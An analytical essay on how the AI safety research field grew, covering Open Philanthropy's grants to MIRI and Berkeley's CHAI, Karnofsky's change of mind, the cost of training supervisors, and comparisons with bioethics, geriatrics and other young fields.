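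The reception of *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that making an AI system's values match people's was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms persuasive. He had supposed that AI researchers were silent because of the argument about tools and agents, but he saw none of them use it.

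The book may have succeeded where a similar argument from MIRI failed partly because its author was an Oxford philosopher. But it was also better written, by Karnofsky's account, and it appeared as excitement about deep learning was growing. Either difference could explain some of the reception. Karnofsky was also relying partly on what friends told him about their colleagues, so his account is better evidence of how the book affected one donor than of how the whole field received it.

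The Future of Life Institute held the Puerto Rico conference a few months later, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Karnofsky's organisation had paused its investigation of AI risk to wait for it. About 80 people attended, mostly AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. They included Russell and the presidents of two of the main AI associations, Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). The MIRI staff member who wrote it had expected to argue about whether superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, but found that the participants quickly agreed there were many challenges ahead.

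By the end, almost everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and thousands of others signed it later. The signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than their number suggests. The Future of Life Institute had chosen whom to invite, and researchers who thought the subject absurd had little reason to fly to Puerto Rico. Signers gave up nothing and did not commit to changing their research. The wording was also broad enough that people could sign without believing that AI could destroy humanity. Karnofsky recognised this and did not treat the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He was impressed instead that no strong counterarguments had come up at an event where he would have expected to hear them.

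Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority two months later. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that the experts whose silence had worried him did not exist, because no academic field had the relevant expertise. He called this the most important reason he changed his mind. He had also learned more about deep learning, which made him less confident that advanced AI would take the form of tools. He had come to trust the effective altruism movement more, and he thought that MIRI had become better run.

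### The grants to MIRI

A donor can accept a subject as legitimate and still have doubts about an organisation that works on it. Open Philanthropy was in this position in 2016, when it considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. That would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers at MIRI, which then had seven research fellows. Instead, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year.

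The main reason was its low opinion of MIRI's research. It had asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to assess recent work, and most of them found it unimpressive. But it was unsure of its verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to judge. It thought someone could make a case for any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount it felt would most accurately signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. The sum was close to what it expected to offer fairly senior academics in the field. MIRI (2016) still described the grant as its largest ever, and said that, along with a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, it would help to double the research team again.

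In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the increase. An unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation among peers had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made several other AI grants by then, so it was less worried that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

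Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given most of its technical advisers' opinions and arguments. If the review accounted for the whole increase, one respected person's opinion was worth $750,000 a year to MIRI, or $2.25 million over the three years. The true figure is probably lower, because the worry about signalling had also faded. The review's value came partly from the reviewer's reputation, but it also gave Open Philanthropy evidence about the quality of work that its staff had found hard to judge. When a donor cannot assess research directly, it is almost impossible to separate the standing of the people who praise the research from the evidence that it is good.

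MIRI also does not seem to have been simply short of money around the time of the 2016 grant. It had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, though its director said he would stop spending extra time on fundraising only once it had a larger budget and two years of reserves.

### What the tests show

If a lack of legitimacy was holding the field back, an endorsement should have been very valuable. The clearest evidence that endorsements mattered comes from donors. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky wrote that clear public statements from Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supporting MIRI's specific arguments would shift his views somewhat. He also said he would probably try to raise more money for MIRI if new arguments convinced him it was an outstanding opportunity. There is no comparable evidence for researchers. Nobody seems to have measured how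 much extra pay or job security an AI researcher would have wanted to work openly on safety in 2012.

MIRI's behaviour in 2011 is more revealing, because people usually try to make up for what they lack. Its staff told Karnofsky that two of them were trying to publish the group's ideas in academia, partly to improve its prestige, and that another was trying to place a paper or two at a conference on advanced AI. They were also thinking of setting up a panel of recognised experts to interpret the scientific literature on subjects such as nutrition. This had nothing to do with AI, but it would have shown that the people behind it were competent.

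When Karnofsky asked whether much more money would let the charity expand, its representatives said they had no immediate plans for it. The charity spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Charities seldom tell a potential donor that they don't need money, so this answer is more credible than a request for more would have been. Tallinn, by then one of the charity's donors, also thought it had enough for its current work, though he wanted it to consider how it could use more. The representatives added that a project to build a safe AI system could one day cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the right groundwork and team.

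Even so, their concern about safety limited how far they pursued legitimacy. Karnofsky suggested that they develop products such as speech recognition or translation software, which would bring in both money and prestige. The staff were reluctant, because publishing general techniques for building AI might help someone else build a dangerous system first. Some of MIRI's obscurity therefore came from its own beliefs, and a donor or distinguished professor could not easily have removed it.

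The early pattern of funding also fits a shortage of legitimacy, which should favour donors who don't need experts to tell them what is worth supporting. Tallinn was one such donor. MIRI's staff said he had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, and started donating when he couldn't find one. He told Karnofsky that he put the probability of dying in an AI disaster above 10%, and compared the search for safety methods to looking for a cure for a terminal disease. Someone with those beliefs has little reason to wait for endorsements. FHI is a partial exception because it belonged to Oxford, but it was a philosophers' institute and did not need a computer science department's approval.

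The remaining test is whether growth followed when legitimacy improved. Donors responded quickly. Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a priority both came within about two months of the Puerto Rico conference. Researchers responded more slowly. About 300 teams applied for the FLI grants, but the grants offered money as well as respectability. In 2020, five years after thousands of people signed the open letter, only 0.5% of the papers at ten leading conferences were about safety. If researchers had stayed away mainly because they lacked permission from senior colleagues, the letter should have had a larger effect.

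In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a much blunter endorsement, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement was clearly about catastrophe. Safety's share of papers at the same conferences more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

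The growth in papers after 2023 is consistent with an earlier shortage of legitimacy, but on its own it is weak evidence of one, because ChatGPT had appeared only six months before the statement. ChatGPT gave researchers a powerful system to study and gave companies a commercial reason to want reliable models. It may also have prompted some people to sign. Very few of the additional papers were about deception or loss of control, which are closer to the signatories' concerns. Comparing departments whose senior members signed with similar departments whose senior members did not would help to isolate the statement's effect.

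### Indifference and hostility

The 25 conversations suggest that it may be misleading to say the field lacked legitimacy. If most AI researchers had no strong opinion about safety, the field's problem was obscurity, which calls for a different remedy. An unknown subject needs clear papers, talks and introductions, while a disreputable one needs respected people to risk their reputations by supporting it.

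The objection is probably right about most researchers. Tallinn, Karnofsky's friends and Open Philanthropy's staff all found that people were more often unfamiliar with AI safety than opposed to it. Fear of looking foolish probably mattered most to the few people who knew the subject well enough to consider working on it. But the field needed these people most, so even a mild stigma that affected only them could have slowed its growth. A few senior recruits would have made the subject better known as well as more respectable.

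Researchers' indifference can also do as much damage as hostility when donors misread it. For Karnofsky, the fact that experts weren't defending MIRI was reason enough to withhold support, whether or not any attacked it. A donor who reasons this way will treat a subject that experts have never examined almost exactly like one they have examined and rejected. The field could therefore have been short of money because of its standing even if hardly any researchers had a low opinion of it.

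### How far Karnofsky's case applies to other donors

Most of the evidence about donors comes from one man, who has published an unusual amount about his own mistakes. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all gave money to the field, and at least Thiel and Tallinn did so without waiting for the AI profession's approval. We can't tell from their example how many others considered MIRI and decided not to give because no professors supported it, since people rarely publish their reasons for not donating.

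Karnofsky still has considerable sympathy for people who reason as he used to, and in the longer account he describes his old outlook as fairly widespread. That outlook is sensible for most subjects, since anyone who funds research outside their own expertise has to trust somebody. His views also affected other people's donations. GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate MIRI, and he published his critique partly so that MIRI would lose support if it could not answer his objections.

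Above all, Karnofsky's reasoning determined when the field's largest later donor would arrive. GiveWell announced the project that became Open Philanthropy in September 2011 and named AI risk as a priority in March 2015. If expert approval had been his only condition and the experts had given it by 2011, the money could have started to arrive up to three and a half years sooner. Their approval would have saved less time than that, because he also doubted MIRI's research and management, and the new project needed time to choose its subjects and hire staff. MIRI had also told him in February 2011 that it had no immediate plans for more money, so even a fully convinced donor that year would have had to find other researchers to fund, or pay to train them.

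## Whether money could buy senior researchers and legitimacy

A donor who cannot find enough researchers to fund can pay to train some, and one who thinks a subject has too little standing can pay for a centre at a respected university. Both payments convert money into supervisors or legitimacy. If this conversion is cheap and quick, a shortage of supervisors in 2016 may have resulted from a shortage of money in 2010. If it is slow, or can't start without the right people, even a rich donor in 2010 might have done little to prevent that shortage.

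### Price, delay and starting conditions

The price of converting money into senior researchers is what a donor must spend to get one more supervisor, including the cost of trainees who leave or never teach anyone. The conversion takes at least as long as the training, and it can't start unless trainees have someone to learn from.

Suppose a donor spends *F* on training over *T* years, and each new supervisor costs *q*. Suppose also that *E* established researchers are willing to teach, and that each can produce *kp* new supervisors in that time, as in the growth rule for supervisors. The number of new supervisors after *T* years is then

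min(*F*/*q*, *kp* × *E*)

If nobody is willing to teach, a donor can't train new researchers at any price. If a few people are willing, money helps up to a limit, which rises once the first trainees begin to teach. A donor can also try to raise *E* directly by recruiting established researchers from neighbouring subjects. This is quicker than training beginners, but those researchers already have work they like.

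Legitimacy is harder to price because it has no unit, and it is awkward to buy openly. Researchers value a professor's endorsement because they think it reflects the professor's own judgement, so they will trust it less if they suspect a donor paid for it. A donor can more plausibly help people who already hold a view by giving them time, students and a platform.

### The Berkeley centre

CHAI is the best-documented attempt in AI safety to use one grant to gain both senior researchers and legitimacy. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. Russell would lead it with seven other professors, three at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at Michigan. Open Philanthropy hoped that the centre would bring new researchers into AI safety, let those already interested spend more time on it, and give the subject a secure place within machine learning.

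Money was scarce at this centre. Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had already committed most of this or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide much soon. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant came to $1.1 million a year, so he could still have used more.

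Another leader like Russell would have been much harder to find. Open Philanthropy thought he was more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. A donor who wanted a second centre like his would have had to choose a leader who was less senior, less focused on those risks or further from the mainstream.

Some of Russell's colleagues were already involved too. According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2020), he and Anca Dragan taught a course on human-compatible AI in the spring of 2016. With Pieter Abbeel and their student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, they had also written a paper on how a machine could learn what a person wants by cooperating with that person. The grant gave these researchers more time and students, but they already thought the subject mattered.

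When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. If half of such centres succeed, a donor must found two on average to get one that works, which doubles the price of a successful centre.

CHAI probably met the spending target, or came close. An outside estimate based on its accounts put its 2019 budget at around $3 million. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a verdict on the centre's reputation, but its later grants suggest it was satisfied. In November 2019 it added $200,000 for research by students and postdocs, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2019) by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1,126,160 for a computing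 cluster, through a non-profit that supports the centre.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the January 2021 renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, a figure updated in April 2024. The original sum was probably about $600,000 lower, because EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives a total of just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. The updated figure comes to about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual amount of the founding grant.

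Other donors gave far less. According to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave just under $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000, together about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave. These figures leave out some donors, including the Leverhulme Trust. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That application seems to have failed, since his later reports describe CHAI as relying on gifts. The centre may have made AI safety more respectable, but it had not yet made the field easy to fund from ordinary academic sources.

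### The centre's students

By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators and around 30 graduate students and postdocs. Roughly 25 of these were doctoral students, or about three per professor. CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 former doctoral students and their later jobs. The table below sorts them by when they started their doctorates, because students who had already arrived by 2016 can't be credited entirely to a grant made that August.

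| Later position | Started by 2016 | Started in 2017 or later | No start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head of an AI safety organisation | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other staff at an AI safety organisation | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Other company | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These are good jobs, but the grant contributed least to the most impressive ones. All three professors, at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, had started their doctorates by 2013. Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, came to CHAI from another laboratory through a collaboration with Dragan and finished her doctorate in 2017. These researchers were well into their training before CHAI existed, though it may have influenced what they chose to study.

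A later count has the same problem. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) wrote that six CHAI students completed doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. One of the six jobs he lists, at Oregon State University, went to Karthika Mohan, who had been a postdoc at CHAI and already had a doctorate from UCLA. The other five had all started by 2016.

Students who began after the grant took much longer to become useful as supervisors. Dan Hendrycks and Smitha Milli, the first on the list to finish, did so in 2022, six years after Open Philanthropy's decision. Adam Gleave followed in 2023. Gleave founded FAR AI, a safety research organisation, and Hendrycks became director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Hendrycks might well have done similar work at Berkeley without CHAI, so CHAI's donors may not deserve credit for that statement. Dawn Song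 and Jacob Steinhardt co-authored all four of the papers by Hendrycks that Russell lists, and neither was among the eight professors named in the founding grant.

Money produces senior researchers faster when it is spent on people who are already partly trained. Rohin Shah started a doctorate on programming languages in 2014 and moved to CHAI in 2017. The centre gave him a place to work on AI safety, but he first had to be convinced that the subject was important. In 2020 he accepted a job at DeepMind, where he joined the technical safety team.

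One case fits the growth rule almost exactly. Sadigh supervised Erdem Bıyık's doctorate at Stanford, which he finished in 2022, five years after she finished her own. He then spent a year as a postdoc at Berkeley with Russell and Dragan before becoming an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. Sadigh and Bıyık both work largely on robots that learn from people, so whether this case shows growth in AI safety depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Russell judged that 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had written since July 2016 were directly related to CHAI's goals. One of his examples was a paper on relieving road congestion with self-driving cars, which he argued was an early study of how large numbers of people and AI systems will interact. His argument is reasonable, but an engineer who had never heard of AI safety could have written the same paper.

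These figures allow a rough estimate of what it costs to train a new supervisor. A budget of $3 million for about 30 students and postdocs comes to $100,000 a year each, or $500,000 for a five-year doctorate. Five of the 15 alumni became professors or heads of safety organisations. If a third of students become supervisors, each new supervisor costs about $1.5 million, and the founding grant would pay for fewer than four. Eight professors with three students each could train eight new supervisors in five years. That would cost $12 million, almost exactly the size of the renewal.

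The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some students had fellowships or money from their advisers' other grants, which would raise the true cost of each, but the budget also paid for workshops, policy work and administration, which would lower it. An alumni page may favour people with prominent jobs, and not every professor or director supervises safety research. Still, $100,000 a year for a student is far below the extra $1 million a year that Myers estimated it takes to shift an established medical researcher's direction slightly. Training beginners seems to be cheaper than redirecting established researchers, but the donor has to wait five or six years.

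Some evidence also suggests that CHAI reached the limit set by its professors. A record six doctoral students joined in autumn 2020. Russell counted eight new graduate students from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, so if those six are among them, only two joined in 2021. In the next report, *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counted two more for the year to April 2023. By then, the yearly grant had more than doubled. CHAI may have preferred to spend on postdocs, of whom it added three that year, or the pandemic may have disrupted its plans. But the pattern fits the formula's prediction for when money is no longer scarce and the number of willing supervisors becomes the limit.

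### What the centre did for the subject's standing

Russell wrote in 2020 that "legitimacy building" was one of CHAI's goals. The idea was that if its researchers were open about wanting to reduce the risks from AI, others would find it easier to publish papers and write grant proposals on the subject. CHAI aimed most of its papers at the leading mainstream conferences for the same reason.

There are some signs that this worked. The admissions committee for Berkeley's AI laboratory noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI. Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 90 in 2019, and to 150 when it moved online in 2020. Just over half of the 2020 attendees reported making significant changes to their work as a result. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about the dangers of misaligned AI. His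 hiring is good evidence of legitimacy, because the committee was risking one of its own posts.

The workshops look particularly cheap. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* estimates that in-person ones cost about $1,000 per attendee, so the 2019 meeting cost under $100,000. If even one established researcher in 50 took up safety because of a workshop, each recruit would cost $50,000, a thirtieth of the estimated cost of training a new supervisor. But past participants recommended most of the guests, so the guests were probably already sympathetic, and a "significant change" reported in a survey can be much less than a change of research topic.

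Almost all this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Russell was reporting to donors. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thought CHAI's ability to give the subject academic legitimacy was likely to be especially valuable, but relied on current and former Open Philanthropy staff for that judgement. None of the figures compares CHAI's department with a similar one that had no such centre.

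Some of CHAI's influence also came from things no donor had paid for. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use, has covered the risks of AI systems with badly chosen goals at length since its fourth edition in 2020. In 2019, three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, praised Russell's general-audience book, *Human Compatible*. The centre may have given him more time to write, but people listened to him because of the reputation he had built over three decades. His support had also helped to change Karnofsky's mind before Open Philanthropy gave him any money.

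Four years after the grant, few AI researchers outside CHAI had followed its example. The count of safety papers at ten leading conferences came to only 34 in 2020. CHAI's researchers had eight papers that year in the main programme of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. If all eight qualified as safety papers, CHAI alone would account for nearly a quarter of the total, but at least a few probably didn't, since they dealt with general topics such as robot planning and prediction.

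### Professors, students and places to meet

Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, explained in a talk why a single kind of grant might not be enough. A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can agree on which questions matter. He called these "chickens and eggs" because each is hard to get without the others. Students who care about AI safety and advisers willing to host them can do little without each other. If they never meet other people in the field, they may work on different problems or publish where others in the field don't look.

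These are complements, so funding only one would make it look as if money couldn't buy senior researchers or legitimacy, even if funding all three together would work. CHAI had the advantage of providing all three at once.

In 2017, Dewey was optimistic that Open Philanthropy's money could bring more researchers into technical safety work, because universities already employed people with the right skills. He found it easier than expected to interest AI researchers in the problems Open Philanthropy cared about. At a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, the participants quickly found links between those problems and their existing work. He was much less confident about AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. No academic field had people with the right mix of skills, and he said Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build one.

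He also described the process as slow and personal. Open Philanthropy gave some professors small planning grants to discuss their interests at length with its staff, because its priorities were unusual and hard to explain. Such discussions take time from people who understand the subject, and when those people are rare, a larger budget does not speed up conversion much.

**Montreal.** Russell was already committed to AI safety when he got his grant, so Open Philanthropy's grant to Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms is a better test of whether money can win over senior researchers. Dewey described the grant in 2017 as recent and large. The institute was expecting new students that autumn, and Open Philanthropy hoped to involve them in safety research.

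The grant may have made Bengio more familiar with the arguments before he called *Human Compatible* "essential reading" in 2019 and signed the statement on extinction in 2023. A donor could point to it as an early investment in one of the subject's most influential supporters. But Geoffrey Hinton signed the same statement, and he wasn't among the academics Dewey named as grantees. Progress in AI gave both men a strong reason to worry, whoever paid for their research. To say more about the grant's effect, we would need Bengio's own account of how his views changed, or a record of what the Montreal students went on to study.

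Dewey's other plan was to support students directly, where Open Philanthropy had until then mostly paid for them through their professors' grants. He hoped to offer fellowships to doctoral students in machine learning from the autumn of 2017, and Open Philanthropy started doing so in 2018. He expected many of the best ideas to come from students who started thinking about safety early and had the freedom to try different approaches.

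Fellowships partly make up for the shortage of supervisors. A student with their own funding can work on safety at a university where no professor has a grant for it, if an adviser will tolerate the subject. But the student still needs good advice about which safety problems to choose, and an adviser who only tolerates the subject can't give it. Fellows therefore rely on workshops and other fellows for this advice far more than students at CHAI do.

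Fellows' later careers would be a poor measure of what the money achieved, because a prestigious fellowship goes to students who are already likely to get good jobs, and some will have been planning to work on safety anyway. A fair test would compare the weakest winners with the strongest applicants who just missed out, and count how many in each group were working on safety several years later. Counting how many became professors would not be enough, since they could all do so in other fields and add no supervisors to safety. No such comparison seems to be public. Fellows might also relabel their existing work as safety research, but the risk is lower than with grants to professors, because a student starting a doctorate has less old work to relabel.

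A donor can also gain legitimacy by sharing the cost of an established institution's grants. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a research programme on AI safety that Open Philanthropy partly funded. A university department that would be wary of an unfamiliar foundation regards an NSF grant as a mark of success, and the grant helps a young professor's case for promotion. The NSF also supplies reviewers, which saves the donor's staff a great deal of time.

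The drawback is some loss of control. Reviewers from mainstream computer science will tend to favour safety problems that resemble their own field's, so a programme like this is likely to make the subject respectable partly by broadening it. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, with NSF money and 51 attendees, in October 2022. ChatGPT appeared a month later, so the agency's interest did not depend entirely on the excitement that followed. But the workshop came six years after Russell's application for a large NSF grant, and by then AI was far more capable. Nobody can tell from this sequence whether Open Philanthropy could have bought the same partnership in 2016.

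### Other young fields

Other fields have longer histories to judge from than CHAI does. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), part of Open Philanthropy's research on philanthropy, examines how donors built up young fields. It concludes that most of the obvious methods, such as paying for centres, fellowships, courses and conferences, have been tried and often work. The table also includes molecular biology, based on *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), an essay on how the Rockefeller Foundation helped to create that field. The last column is a judgement about which input was scarcest when the donors arrived.

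| Field | Donors' money | Time | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | $10–20m, late 1960s and 1970s | About 15 years | Paid posts |
| American geriatrics | $451m from one foundation by 2012 | About 30 years | People able to train others |
| Law and economics | At least $4.45m in 1985–89, plus earlier and later grants | About 40 years | A place in elite law schools |
| Molecular biology | About 80% of one Rockefeller division's budget | About 20 years | Researchers and working methods |
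| Molecular nanotechnology | Enough to survive | Still small after 30 years | Respect from chemists, or a feasible goal |
| Cryonics | Enough to survive | Still small after 50 years | Respect from cryobiologists, or a feasible goal |

Bioethics is the most encouraging case for a donor. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers did, and donors gave them places to work. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, and in 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one in ethics or bioethics.

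However, money did not give bioethicists their authority. Government commissions and courts turned to them because American doctors had left medical ethics alone. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Baker, who argues that European medical societies kept control of medical ethics and that bioethicists there remained secondary figures, even though the new technologies raised the same questions. If Baker is right, the American donors were lucky to be funding bioethics in America rather than Europe. AI safety is also less able than bioethics to grow outside the established profession, because most technical safety research needs people who can build AI systems, whereas a philosopher can write about transplants without knowing how to perform one.

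Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, had the opposite problem. By the early 1980s it had journals, textbooks and professional societies, so it was accepted as a proper subject, but it was too small for the number of Americans who would soon be old. The John A. Hartford Foundation paid for centres, doctoral students, research and the training of trainers. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach it. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford. The case is good evidence that money can produce supervisors when legitimacy is already there, but it took 560 grants over three decades, at an average of about $15 million a year.

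Donors helped buy both senior researchers and legitimacy for law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to study law. The field started at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because a donor helped to hire one of its founders. From the 1970s the legal scholar Henry Manne raised money for courses that taught economics to law professors and judges, and for fellowships that sent economists to law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 got academic jobs. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at the leading law schools, and once a few of them had one, others felt they had to keep up. Such rivalry makes legitimacy cheaper for a donor, because the first few universities help to persuade the rest. But by then the subject had been developing at Chicago for several decades.

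Molecular biology also took about 20 years, even with an unusually patient donor. Warren Weaver took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932 and devoted most of its budget to applying the methods of physics to biology. Many key experiments failed or barely worked during the first five years. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel Prizes, and 15 of them had gone to people Rockefeller had funded, on average two decades before. This record is impressive, but the account comes from a great admirer of Weaver, and a foundation that funds most of a small field will fund most of its prizewinners whether or not it speeds up their work. Weaver also had to wait even though he had equivalents of Russell in the physicist Max Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria, on whom he depended to recruit talented young scientists one at a time.

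Donors could keep advocates of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics employed, but couldn't buy them legitimacy or make anyone else want to work with them. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, and cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. By one cryonics supporter's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott a company that sold them storage vessels.

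Muehlhauser stresses that he is very unsure whether this hostility held the fields back, since they may have stayed small because their central ideas don't work. But Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had put off mainstream researchers in much the same way, so money spent on publicity for AI safety in the 2000s could have lowered the subject's legitimacy. A donor would have had to choose the right people to fund as well as give enough money.

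### The fields that nobody remembers

Most of these examples are successes, so they are a poor guide to how often conversion works. Muehlhauser started with earlier collections of philanthropic success stories, suggestions from colleagues and fields he already knew about, then chose cases that had helpful sources and resembled AI safety as it was in 2016. A field that faded away after ten years of foundation support is unlikely to have a good written history, or any at all.

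The resulting bias can be large. Suppose donors tried to build 100 fields and 20 of them grew. If historians wrote about 15 of the successes and only four of the 80 failures, someone who read every history would see a success rate of 79% (15 out of 19), when the true rate was 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The case studies show that donors can sometimes turn money into researchers and respectability, but not how likely a donor to AI safety would have been to do so in 2005.

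They can't show what would have happened without the donors, either. Muehlhauser's other examples include the American environmental movement, which grew very quickly in the 1960s and 1970s with much support from ordinary members. Foundations gave important early money to many of its organisations, but public concern was rising so fast that some version of the movement would surely have grown anyway.

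In a separate set of short histories, *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment partly correct for the neglect of failures. They considered ten technologies in detail and judged that two had never become established fields: atomically precise manufacturing (the aim of molecular nanotechnology) and a programme to reverse ageing. They call their explanations speculative, and the ten technologies aren't a random sample, so a failure rate of 20% is not much more reliable than one taken from success stories.

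Their list does allow a useful comparison between atomically precise manufacturing, which failed to become a field, and DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA and succeeded. One scientist, Ned Seeman, spent 20 years developing DNA techniques that others could use. New groups joined in the early 2000s, once the tools were good enough to make exciting things. Research on RNA vaccines stalled in the 1990s because the treatment had deadly side effects in animals, and funders lost interest until two scientists found a way round the problem about ten years later. In quantum computing, the US government announced funding after the 1994 discovery of an algorithm that threatened widely used codes. In all three fields, a technical advance brought in new people and money.

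## Whether the field lacked workable research problems

In AI, the technical advance was deep learning, which became much more powerful as AI safety began to grow. Money, supervisors and legitimacy may therefore have mattered less than they seem to. Before deep learning, a newcomer with a salary, a good supervisor and a sympathetic department might still have found little useful work to do.

This explanation has two versions, which are easily confused but have different implications for an early donor. In the first, the field was short of workable problems until AI progress gave researchers systems to experiment on. In the second, AI progress raised money, recruits and legitimacy together, so the rise in all three is poor evidence of which one mattered.

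### Problems as a fourth input

A research problem is workable if a competent newcomer can make progress on it within a year or two and can tell whether the progress is real. Getting a simulated robot to move a block without breaking the vases around it meets this definition, but making a superintelligent machine safe does not.

Let *Q* be the number of researchers whom the known workable problems can keep busy. The earlier formula then becomes

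*N* = min(*M*/*c*, *s* × *S*, *W*, *Q*)

In the example, the field could pay about 12 researchers, supervise 18 and recruit 40. If *Q* were 8, only eight people could do useful work, and more money, supervisors or recruits would not increase that number. If *Q* were 15, more money would add only about three researchers, instead of the six that supervision would allow.

A common cause makes the binding constraint harder to identify, but there still is one. Suppose research problems are plentiful and AI progress doubles the money, the supervisors and the recruits at once, so the field grows from about 12 researchers to about 23. Someone who had tracked only the money or only the recruits would credit the growth to whichever they had tracked. In this example money was the binding constraint, and doubling the budget alone would have raised the number of researchers to 18.

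### Signs of a shortage

In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had long thought AI risk important and neglected, but that tractability had been his "biggest reservation". He had thought highly advanced AI might be more than a century away, and had put significant weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much by then that current technical work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he now saw at least a 10% chance of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution within 20 years. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that there was plenty to do no matter when such AI arrived. He added that it would be difficult to build a community of researchers without concrete technical challenges.

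This is good evidence that a lack of visible problems put off one major donor. It is weaker evidence that the problems didn't exist, since he found out about them by asking. He also saw few "shovel-ready" grants, but that reflected his staff's limited time as much as the state of the research. In the same post, he judged that by 2016 there was little dedicated technical work compared with the number of open questions.

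MIRI's early research plan is more consistent with a shortage of workable problems. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems was difficult or impossible to begin without working designs for them. They looked for parts that could start anyway, such as defining what it means for a machine to learn well when it is part of the world it is learning about. The standard theory of an ideal learner treats the learner as separate from its surroundings. A mathematician could start on this problem with pencil and paper, but someone skilled in training neural networks had nothing to train. Farquhar noted in his 2017 review for AI Impacts that the agenda put little emphasis on deep learning.

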